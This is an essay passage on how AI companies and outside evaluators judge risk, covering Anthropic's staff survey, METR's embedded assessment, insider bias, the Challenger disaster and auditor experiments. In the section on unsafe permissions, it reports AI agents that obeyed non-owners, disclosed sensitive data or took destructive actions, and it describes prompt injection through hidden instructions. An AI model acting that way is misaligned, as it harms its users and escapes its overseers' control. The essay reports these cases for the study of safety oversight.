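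In correspondence, Anthropic gave METR examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 made, along with index results and an analysis of how staff used the model. METR found that this material added meaningful evidence of low risk. A description of a mistake is also easier to assess than a staff vote, because another researcher can judge whether a competent junior colleague would have made the same mistake and can later test whether a new model still makes it.

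### What sixteen answers can establish

Suppose the 16 respondents had been a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, had answered independently and had all said no. If a share *p* of all such researchers would say yes, the chance that all 16 say no is (1 − *p*)^16, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 17 per cent. At the 95 per cent confidence level, a unanimous "no" is therefore compatible with up to about one in six researchers disagreeing. With the seven respondents for Sonnet 4.5, the limit is about 35 per cent. Anthropic would need about 300 unanimous answers to lower the limit to 1 per cent.

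The result depends more on how Anthropic treated the five people it followed up with than on the small size of the sample. If their first answers count as "yes", the share in the sample is 31 per cent, and the upper limit for all researchers is about 55 per cent. If those answers count as misunderstandings, and the one person who never answered directly is left out, there are 15 answers with no "yes" and the limit is 18 per cent.

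The 17 per cent is an upper limit on the share of researchers who would say yes, not the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, since all of them could be wrong together. How much the staff's answers should change an estimate of that probability depends on how likely they would be to notice a crossing and whether they would notice independently. Suppose an assessor initially gives a 10 per cent chance that the model has crossed the threshold, each researcher would have a 30 per cent chance of noticing if it had, and nobody ever raises a false alarm. If the 16 researchers form their opinions independently, the chance that all of them would miss a crossing is 0.7^16, or about 0.3 per cent. The assessor's estimate then falls to less than a tenth of 1 per cent if none of them reports one. But if they all rely on the same impression, so that either everyone notices or nobody does,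 the chance that all of them would miss it is 70 per cent, and the estimate falls only to about 7 per cent.

Anthropic's researchers were probably between these extremes. They worked on different projects but used the same model and scaffolding and talked to one another. Surveying more of them would help less than finding people who had tested the model in different ways.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

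METR had recommended that Anthropic look for earlier signs of faster progress, such as measures of its algorithms' efficiency. That summer, METR began examining such data itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

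The public account, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives several estimates of acceleration based on very different kinds of evidence.

| Basis | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Informal staff polls on Slack | How much faster staff felt they did their own work | 12 times |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | Pace of model improvement since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
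| The same index under other assumptions | The same | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with other developers' models included | The same | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks in October 2026, relative to March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, so it can show a trend even when some of the tests are saturated. It also included models that Anthropic had used internally but never released, which an outsider following product launches would have missed. But the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 to different assumptions about how difficult the tasks are, most of which fit the data about equally well. A slow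 period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also make the later improvement look larger than it is.

METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index might have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The public data are not enough to tell which is right.

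The interviews were more useful for explaining the acceleration than for measuring it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress. Someone in the laboratory would know these things, which benchmark scores don't contain, but the two accounts support different explanations. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Some also described "signs of life", early indications that AI might soon make important contributions to training models without human direction, though METR concluded that AI could not yet do so.

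METR's judgement went beyond the index and the interviews. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, then without AI's contribution it would be only about 1.2 times the old rate. METR did not calculate the 80 per cent from a formula that others could apply, and called it substantially uncertain. Not everyone on the team agreed that the pace had roughly doubled.

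Readers can check little of this reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including measures of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose where redactions mattered. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public cannot see the analysis behind that finding. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument, but other specialists could at least have judged those interpretations for themselves.

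Here, the public mostly lacks private information rather than tacit knowledge. The exception is employees' impressions of the unreleased models, for which METR had to rely on what the employees told it. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to try the models itself, so it could not compare the staff's impressions with its own, as maintainers can when they read AI-written code.

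METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Its access during the review was limited too. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

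### Twelve times as fast, or twice

The staff's estimate of 12 and METR's estimate of 2 may both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for computing power to run it, and the experiment may lead nowhere. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated how much faster researchers would have to be for overall progress to double. Algorithms account for only part of AI progress, so if training runs are not growing any faster, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast as before.

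Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter about equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. If computing power grows no faster than before, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to find improvements two to three times as fast. Improvements also become harder to find once people have made the easy ones, so the speedup has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate of the speedup needed at present is ten times, which she considers surprisingly close to the staff's figure.

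The match supports the staff's estimate less than it seems to, because other reasonable assumptions give different answers. In Redwood Research's rough model, a speedup of about 5.3 would be enough to double the pace of progress, while a real speedup of 12 would nearly triple it. Both results are within METR's range. Staff also voted in the polls with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

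Anthropic's employees seem to have been closer to the truth about the direction of progress than some well-informed outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz argues that people inside the companies had been warning loudly about fast progress, and that others should have taken this as a sign of what their secret information contained. This is fair, but the employees' advantage may have come from that private information, and it doesn't establish that their figure of 12 is more accurate than anyone else's.

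### Crossing a threshold by expectation

Anthropic changed its policy as its evidence changed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways the company can reach the threshold for automated research in the version in force since July 2026. The first is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. The doubling counts only if AI plausibly caused a substantial part of it and the trend, if continued, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. This second route addresses METR's objection that AI can speed up research dramatically without replacing anyone.

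Measuring the pace still leaves a lot to judgement. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk "low" but with less conviction, since its best task-based tests had saturated. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

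Estimates from the index range from 1.1 to 2.9, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical meaning, although the policy attaches consequences to it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside its main assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to precede the danger. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

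On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements are consistent with the policy, which counts the threshold as met when the company either observes or expects a doubling.

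Four days before the filing, Cotra had argued, based on METR's public report, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's figures do not fully settle this, because they compare the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which included the slow period. The policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic had made before AI contributed much, and that pace is harder to double.

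There is a strong case for acting on expectations, because benchmark results show that progress has sped up only after the research behind it is done. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But decisions based on expectations depend on the quality of the forecasts, and as Zinner points out, the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Outsiders could score such forecasts if Anthropic deposited them with METR or another evaluator now and published them once the models were out.

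### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind use experts

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also leave the final decision to people, but their frameworks give tests a more prominent role at the start. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff first run evaluations that they can easily repeat on many models. If the results suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, staff can carry out a "deep dive", which may include red-teaming by human experts, consultations with specialists and studies by outside evaluators. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders decide whether to accept it, and a board committee oversees the process.

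A model meets OpenAI's lower threshold for AI research if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Deciding this takes much the same judgement as Anthropic's question about a drop-in replacement, since someone has to know what such an engineer contributes. OpenAI defines its higher threshold partly by measured progress. A model would reach it if, for several months, a generation's worth of improvement took a fifth of the time it took in 2024. That is a much larger acceleration than the doubling in Anthropic's policy, and waiting several months to confirm it would make the warning late.

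The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on "early warning" evaluations. For each dangerous capability, experts choose the tests in advance and set an alert level, which is meant to trigger before a model reaches the capability. After an alert, they assess how close the model is and what safeguards it needs, and the company's governance bodies review the case. For AI research, one of the levels is a substantial acceleration of progress compared with historical rates, so somebody must also decide what counts as substantial.

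Choosing an alert level in advance has an advantage over a staff survey, because the company cannot easily adjust the level later to suit a model it wants to release. But this approach depends on tests that some models still fail. When every new model sets off the alert, the experts who review the alerts have to make the same judgement that Anthropic asked 16 of its employees to make.

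## Insider bias and ways to limit it

Most of the experts who make these decisions work for the companies whose models they are judging. Insider bias is systematic error caused by a judge's employment, financial interests, loyalties, selection or habituation. Asking more colleagues does not remove it. Averaging the ratings of Goldberg's psychologists cancelled out their individual lapses, but could not have cancelled an error they all shared. An assessor also cannot correct for insider bias just by adding a safety margin to insiders' estimates, because the same pressures can make them overstate or understate a danger.

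### Pressures in both directions

An employee who owns shares in an AI company may lose money if a safety review delays a release, so financial interest usually lowers estimates of the harm the company's product might do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and talking of a $30 trillion market, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for slower AI development. But financial interest can also raise estimates of danger. A model that could do great harm sounds worth paying for, and strict rules may burden small rivals more than a market leader. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, which means getting regulators to serve a company's interests. The most likely result is that staff both exaggerate what their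 model can do and understate the chance that it will do harm in their own company's hands.

Employees who are afraid to contradict their employer shade their risk estimates towards the employer's view. At a company eager to launch, they give lower estimates, as the tester in China may have done when his boss hinted that the defenders ought to win. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had made departing employees promise not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned, a practice the company then dropped. But at a company whose leaders often warn of catastrophe, researchers who think the warnings are exaggerated may keep quiet, which raises the estimates that everyone else hears.

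Selection can also bias insiders' risk estimates in either direction. People who consider AI development intolerably dangerous rarely apply to AI companies, and some employees who come to think so resign, which lowers the average estimate among staff. People who expect little from AI don't apply either, which raises it. The net effect depends on the company. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because they knew the company for some responsible practice. Its staff were therefore probably more worried about AI than most engineers before they started.

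Habituation, or growing used to small failures that did no harm, nearly always lowers risk estimates. Professional interest raises the estimates of people whose job is to find threats, and it affects outside evaluators as much as company staff. A red-teamer who reports nothing for six months may look unnecessary, and a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks may find it easier to raise money when donors are worried.

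The argument that AI company staff overstate danger rests partly on evidence that people who work with AI overstate its abilities. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was speeding up their work when it was slowing them down. Staff who make the same mistake will expect AI to take over research sooner than it does. But AI researchers also greatly underestimated progress in mathematics, so an assessor cannot tell from this record whether to adjust insiders' estimates up or down.

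A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests, so it helps to know what those interests are in each case. In August 2026, as its share sale approached, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating but wanted to reflect its uncertainty, and that senior staff had argued on both sides. This evidence is still ambiguous, because a reputation for candour about risk helps Anthropic recruit.

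### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. The evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching. Thiokol at first advised NASA to wait until the seals would be at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest previous launch.

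Managers at NASA objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. After that earlier cold launch, the engineer Roger Boisjoly had found blackened grease between the seals, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. It looked worse than anything he had seen after a warmer flight, but gas had also got past a seal on a warm day. Boisjoly later told the presidential commission on the accident that NASA had asked him to quantify his concern and that he could not, though he knew the cold was "away from goodness". After NASA's objections, Thiokol's managers conferred without NASA, overruled their engineers and recommended the launch.

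Boisjoly could explain what he feared and why, so his knowledge was only partly tacit. He lacked a number, though the data to calculate one already existed. In the prelaunch discussions, people compared temperatures only for the flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear pattern. The commission added the flights without damage and found that seals had been damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the commission drew the line between warm and cold after seeing the data, but even a rough estimate would have greatly strengthened the engineers' case.

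In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. A NASA safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fair figure for mature rockets and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

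NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before retiring the fleet in 2011, even though it had redesigned the boosters after Challenger. A 1 in 100 chance of loss on each flight would give a 39 per cent chance of losing at least two shuttles, while a 1 in 100,000 chance would give less than a one in a million chance.

NASA's managers had rejected the record of past rockets because those rockets carried no crew. One of their documents described the difference as "numerical probability usage versus engineering judgment", and placed crewed flight under judgement. So it was the managers who appealed to expert judgement, to defend a figure that most of their own engineers would not have given. The engineers' estimates agreed with the statistics.

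The engineers also disagreed with one another. Those at Rocketdyne, which made the shuttle's main engines, estimated the chance of engine failure at 1 in 10,000. NASA's own engineers estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. The engineers' estimates rise with distance from the manufacturer, as one would expect if financial interest or loyalty led insiders to underestimate the risk. But three estimates based on different information cannot prove that it did, and NASA's managers gave a lower figure than any of the engineers.

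NASA's use of formal methods was no better. The O-rings were not supposed to erode, but on one flight hot gas eroded a ring a third of the way to its centre. Because a test ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". They also predicted erosion with a formula fitted to earlier data, though the real erosion could be twice the predicted amount. Feynman objected that nobody understood why the erosion varied, so the damage on the next flight could be much worse.

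The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, when the seals first eroded, engineers and managers studied the damage, found reasons to consider it tolerable and recorded it as an acceptable risk through the official procedures. Similar damage then looked normal, and accepting slightly worse damage required only a small extension of the same reasoning. Vaughan did not think they were knowingly gambling with lives or breaking the rules. Thiokol's engineers had taken part in those earlier decisions, so their hands-on experience contributed to the problem before it led them to give the warning.

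The Challenger case therefore supports using both tacit knowledge and better statistics. An experienced engineer saw a danger in blackened grease, and a simple count of all the flights would have supported his concern. NASA wrongly treated the missing number as a reason to launch. But people remember this warning because the shuttle was lost, and we can't learn from this case how often engineers objected before launches that went well.

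Standards slipped in parts of the shuttle programme, but Feynman thought the flight software was checked to the highest standard. A separate group tested the programs as a suspicious customer would. An error found at that stage caused serious concern, and this had happened only about six times. Yet managers had recently suggested cutting the tests because they were expensive and the software had worked so well.

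### Are AI developers growing used to unsafe permissions?

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that AI developers were normalising deviance in the same way. According to a summary of his essay on the developers' site daily.dev, companies let AI agents act on unreliable output and give them enough access to wipe a hard drive or damage a database. Under competitive pressure, they skip precautions such as human approval and sandboxes, which isolate an agent from other systems, and they mistake an absence of successful attacks for security. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, found the comparison thought-provoking. In prompt injection, attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads, and Willison had long worried that nobody would care about it until it caused spectacular economic harm.

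A record without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If a team gives an agent unrestricted access 1,000 times and nothing goes wrong, the true incident rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a company with 100,000 such runs a month would have 300 incidents a month. The calculation also assumes that the danger stays constant, but attackers may start exploiting a weakness as soon as it becomes profitable.

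There is good evidence that broad permissions are dangerous. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al.) describes an experiment in which 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying out agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. Some of the agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information or took destructive actions. The study presents 11 representative cases but does not estimate how often such failures occur or address whether developers have become less careful.

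Evidence on developers' habits is thinner. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code let it work without approving each action about twice as often as new users did, as Rehberger's argument predicts. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they may have learned to supervise it differently. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to check whether those users still caught the dangerous actions.

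Two of Anthropic's own lapses differ from NASA's because Anthropic had not seen the problems, whereas NASA's staff had seen the eroded seals and accepted them. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that AI models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during evaluations, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Better monitoring would help with such lapses, but it would not have been enough at NASA.

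Anthropic also responded to the missing filters differently from how NASA responded to the erosion. It searched the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse, but still wrote that discovering the missing filters made it more likely that there were other, similar problems it did not know about. A company that had normalised the problem might have taken the search result as reassurance. Anthropic also raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

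The parallel with NASA is closer when AI companies redefine their limits. NASA at first expected sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as the engine it was certifying. It later accepted equal time for some turbine blades, and then stopped counting a cracked blade as a failure unless it broke completely. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to find a similar way around a threshold if a model crosses it and seems harmless. He accepts that rules must sometimes be loosened, but wants a much higher bar for changing them, especially when a release depends on the change. Anthropic had a good reason to reword its threshold for novel weapons, because many useful models already met it when read literally. But NASA's officials also had arguments that seemed logical at the time, so it is safer to have someone with no stake in the launch judge the change.

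### What experiments with auditors found

Auditors face a similar conflict of interest, because the companies they check usually choose and pay them. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman had volunteers value a company on behalf of either its buyer or its seller. Those acting for the seller gave higher valuations, even in private when the researchers paid them for accuracy, which suggests that they believed their biased figures. An employee who sincerely tries to be objective may therefore still be biased, and telling staff to be candid will not correct a bias they do not notice.

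*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, casts doubt on disclosure as a remedy. Some volunteers estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. When the advisers earned more for high estimates and had to disclose this, they exaggerated more than when they could keep it secret. The people they advised discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough. These were brief laboratory tasks, and a professional with a reputation to protect may behave better.

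In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a stronger remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired auditors to measure their pollution. The regulator already certified auditors, could strike them off for inaccurate reports and barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, which was less than the measurements should have cost, so auditors had evidently been skipping some of them.

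All 473 eligible plants in two regions took part in the two-year experiment. For a random half of them, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work.
- They sent a technical agency to repeat a random fifth of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, they linked the auditor's pay to accuracy.

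Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. The new system made such false reports 80 per cent less likely. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution, especially those that had polluted most.

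The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each one contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The result also concerns a different kind of bias from the one Moore and colleagues studied in the laboratory. Auditors who report truthfully at one plant and falsely at another probably know that their false reports are false, and inspections can deter them. Inspections may do less for people who believe their own mistaken estimates, unless they also learn that they were wrong.

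AI companies could copy some parts of this system more easily than others. A second team could repeat a random sample of a company's evaluations, or reread the transcripts behind its scores. But no instrument measures the true chance of a catastrophe, so nobody could check an estimate of it in the same way or pay an evaluator for getting it right.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

The AI counterparts of these remedies are mostly voluntary. The table gives their position in early December 2026.

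| Remedy | In force | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators embedded in a company | At Anthropic, by its own choice | A legal duty for all leading AI companies |
| External review of risk reports | Several reviews of Anthropic's reports | Mandatory testing and auditing |
| Wider staff access to unredacted reports | At each company's discretion | A general right of access |
| Protection for whistleblowers | In California, for some safety staff | Broader federal protection, in a 2025 Senate bill |
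| Disclosure of evaluators' interests | Under METR's own policy | Independence rules like those for accountants |

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026 and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. It also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six METR employees equipment and workspace.

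An embedded evaluator can look for what a company has left out of its published reports. Amodei conceded this advantage when he wrote of such reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a passage that *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) singles out. Evaluators in the building may also hear about worries that employees would never put in writing. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, which gives outsiders a chance to learn some of what insiders know only from experience.

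The drawback is that the evaluators depend on the company they are evaluating. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges believes that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were subject to the rules for financial auditors.

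METR has some of the protections that auditors had in the Gujarat experiment. It is funded by donations and refuses those from employees of leading AI companies, though it does accept free access to models, including Anthropic's. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company. But Anthropic chose METR itself, whereas the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors at random, and no separate agency makes unannounced repeat checks of METR's work. Accenture's independence is more doubtful because it has a commercial partnership with Anthropic.

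METR's published findings are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. METR (2026) criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February report, and in November it questioned the company's view that its July models had not crossed a threshold. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, which was the more important question. It may have agreed because Anthropic was right, but an outsider cannot easily tell.

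Access can also limit what evaluators publish. For its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, METR had agreed that the company could redact any non-public information. Anthropic has less control over what embedded evaluators publish. Syzov (2026) reports for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that the company cannot veto what METR publishes and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, but the category for how models are built could still cover much of the evidence on how fast Anthropic's research is moving.

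Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for a year may also pick up its habits and loyalties. Rotating them might help, but Gujarat's limit of three consecutive years did not prevent widespread false reporting. Access alone is also not enough. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, which is discussing a similar role with Anthropic, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes.

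Other leading companies have promised less. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in 2026, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. In November, Amodei proposed legally requiring embedded evaluators, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports an unenthusiastic response outside Anthropic. A law could address the weakness that Gyges identifies by taking away a company's power to choose or dismiss its evaluators.

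### Reviews, wider access and whistleblowers

Reviewing a finished report requires less access. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage by its models (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, October 2025). METR's staff considered this a step towards rigorous scrutiny but acknowledged that their methods would not have withstood a developer determined to game the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can now demand an outside review of a risk report. It had not demanded one for the August 2026 report by the time Anthropic published it.

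If more employees could read the unredacted version, more of them could notice that an incident was missing. Anthropic tried something similar with a Claude model, giving it access to internal documents and Slack channels and asking whether the draft of the August report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The criticisms in its review, which took 24 minutes, included that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that an informative incident should not have been completely redacted. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but did not fully address them in the report. Employees could do the same check without relying on a model to review an assessment of itself. Wider access increases the risk of leaks, however, and does little about biases that most of the staff share.

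Employees also need to be able to take a warning outside the company. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers to the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection against retaliation covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a deployment engineer who finds a problem may have to rely on other laws. An employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" or break the law. Someone in Boisjoly's position, who could point to the soot and explain the mechanism, would have a good chance of meeting that standard without estimating a probability, but a tester who could say only that a model felt slightly off probably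 would not.

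## Interviews, reviews and incident reports that draw out tacit knowledge

A tester who can say only that a model feels slightly off may have noticed something specific, but asking her why she is worried is a poor way to find out what. People often don't know what guided them, and they give a reason anyway. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of several identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. None of them mentioned its position, and when the researchers asked about it, almost all denied that it could have mattered. Kahneman and Klein cite Nisbett and Wilson when they warn researchers not to expect accurate explanations from decision makers. It works better to ask an expert what she saw and did on a particular occasion, and to infer from her answers what she was responding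 to.

### The critical decision method

The best-developed interview for drawing out tacit knowledge is the critical decision method, which Klein and his colleagues based on recognition-primed decision making. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) describes it as going through the same story several times.

1. **Choose a real incident.** The expert picks a difficult case in which she made the decisions herself and they affected the outcome. She tells the story from beginning to end, and the interviewer interrupts only if she drifts off the subject. An AI tester would describe the last time she stopped a test because something bothered her, not her general worries about AI agents.
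2. **Build a timeline.** The interviewer tells the story back and asks the expert to correct it, and together they put the events in order. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, guidance from the American agency for healthcare research, recommends recording what the person thought and perceived next to physical events such as alarms.
3. **Find the decision points.** These are the moments when the expert changed her mind about what was happening or what to do. One team of researchers helped emergency commanders find them by asking which scenes a Hollywood film of the incident would need.
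4. **Probe for cues.** At each of these moments, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what it meant to her, what she expected next and whether anything was missing.
5. **Ask what a novice would have missed.** Experts take much of their skill for granted, and imagining a beginner in their place helps them to notice it.

The answers can be concrete. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) mentions a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting how many floors of a building she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. No official procedure would contain such a rule, but anyone who could see the building and had a record of departures could test it.

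The method takes a lot of time. Interviews with 31 emergency commanders produced more than 51 hours of recordings. The interviewer also has to know the field well enough to follow the expert's language. It is also hard to apply the method uniformly. Militello, Salwei and colleagues interviewed 102 anaesthesiologists after simulated emergencies for *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, and one of the practical problems was getting a large, scattered team of interviewers to work in the same way. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes the method's use with programmers who were expert at debugging complex computer systems, which is work quite close to AI testing.

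### Nurses who noticed infections early

The method's best-known success came from neonatal intensive care. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) studied nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. As Kahneman and Klein recount, the nurses could not at first describe how they could tell. The researchers took them through specific cases and identified a variety of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in nursing or medical textbooks or journals. A few cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who relied on general medical training could have misread them.

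Crandall and another colleague then confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a training programme for new staff, which spread widely among nurses. The second hospital's results make it unlikely that the cues were the habits of a single ward. But nurses at both hospitals could have learned the same mistaken belief, so their agreement doesn't prove that a cue predicts infection.

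An interviewer who asks only about successes will collect cues that look more reliable than they are. Interviewers can guard against this by also asking about mistakes, as Militello (1995) did in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*. She interviewed 19 nurses at three hospitals about necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease of premature babies. She first asked each nurse for a case in which the nurse had correctly suspected the disease, then for one in which the nurse had suspected it wrongly, and then for one in which the nurse had missed the early signs.

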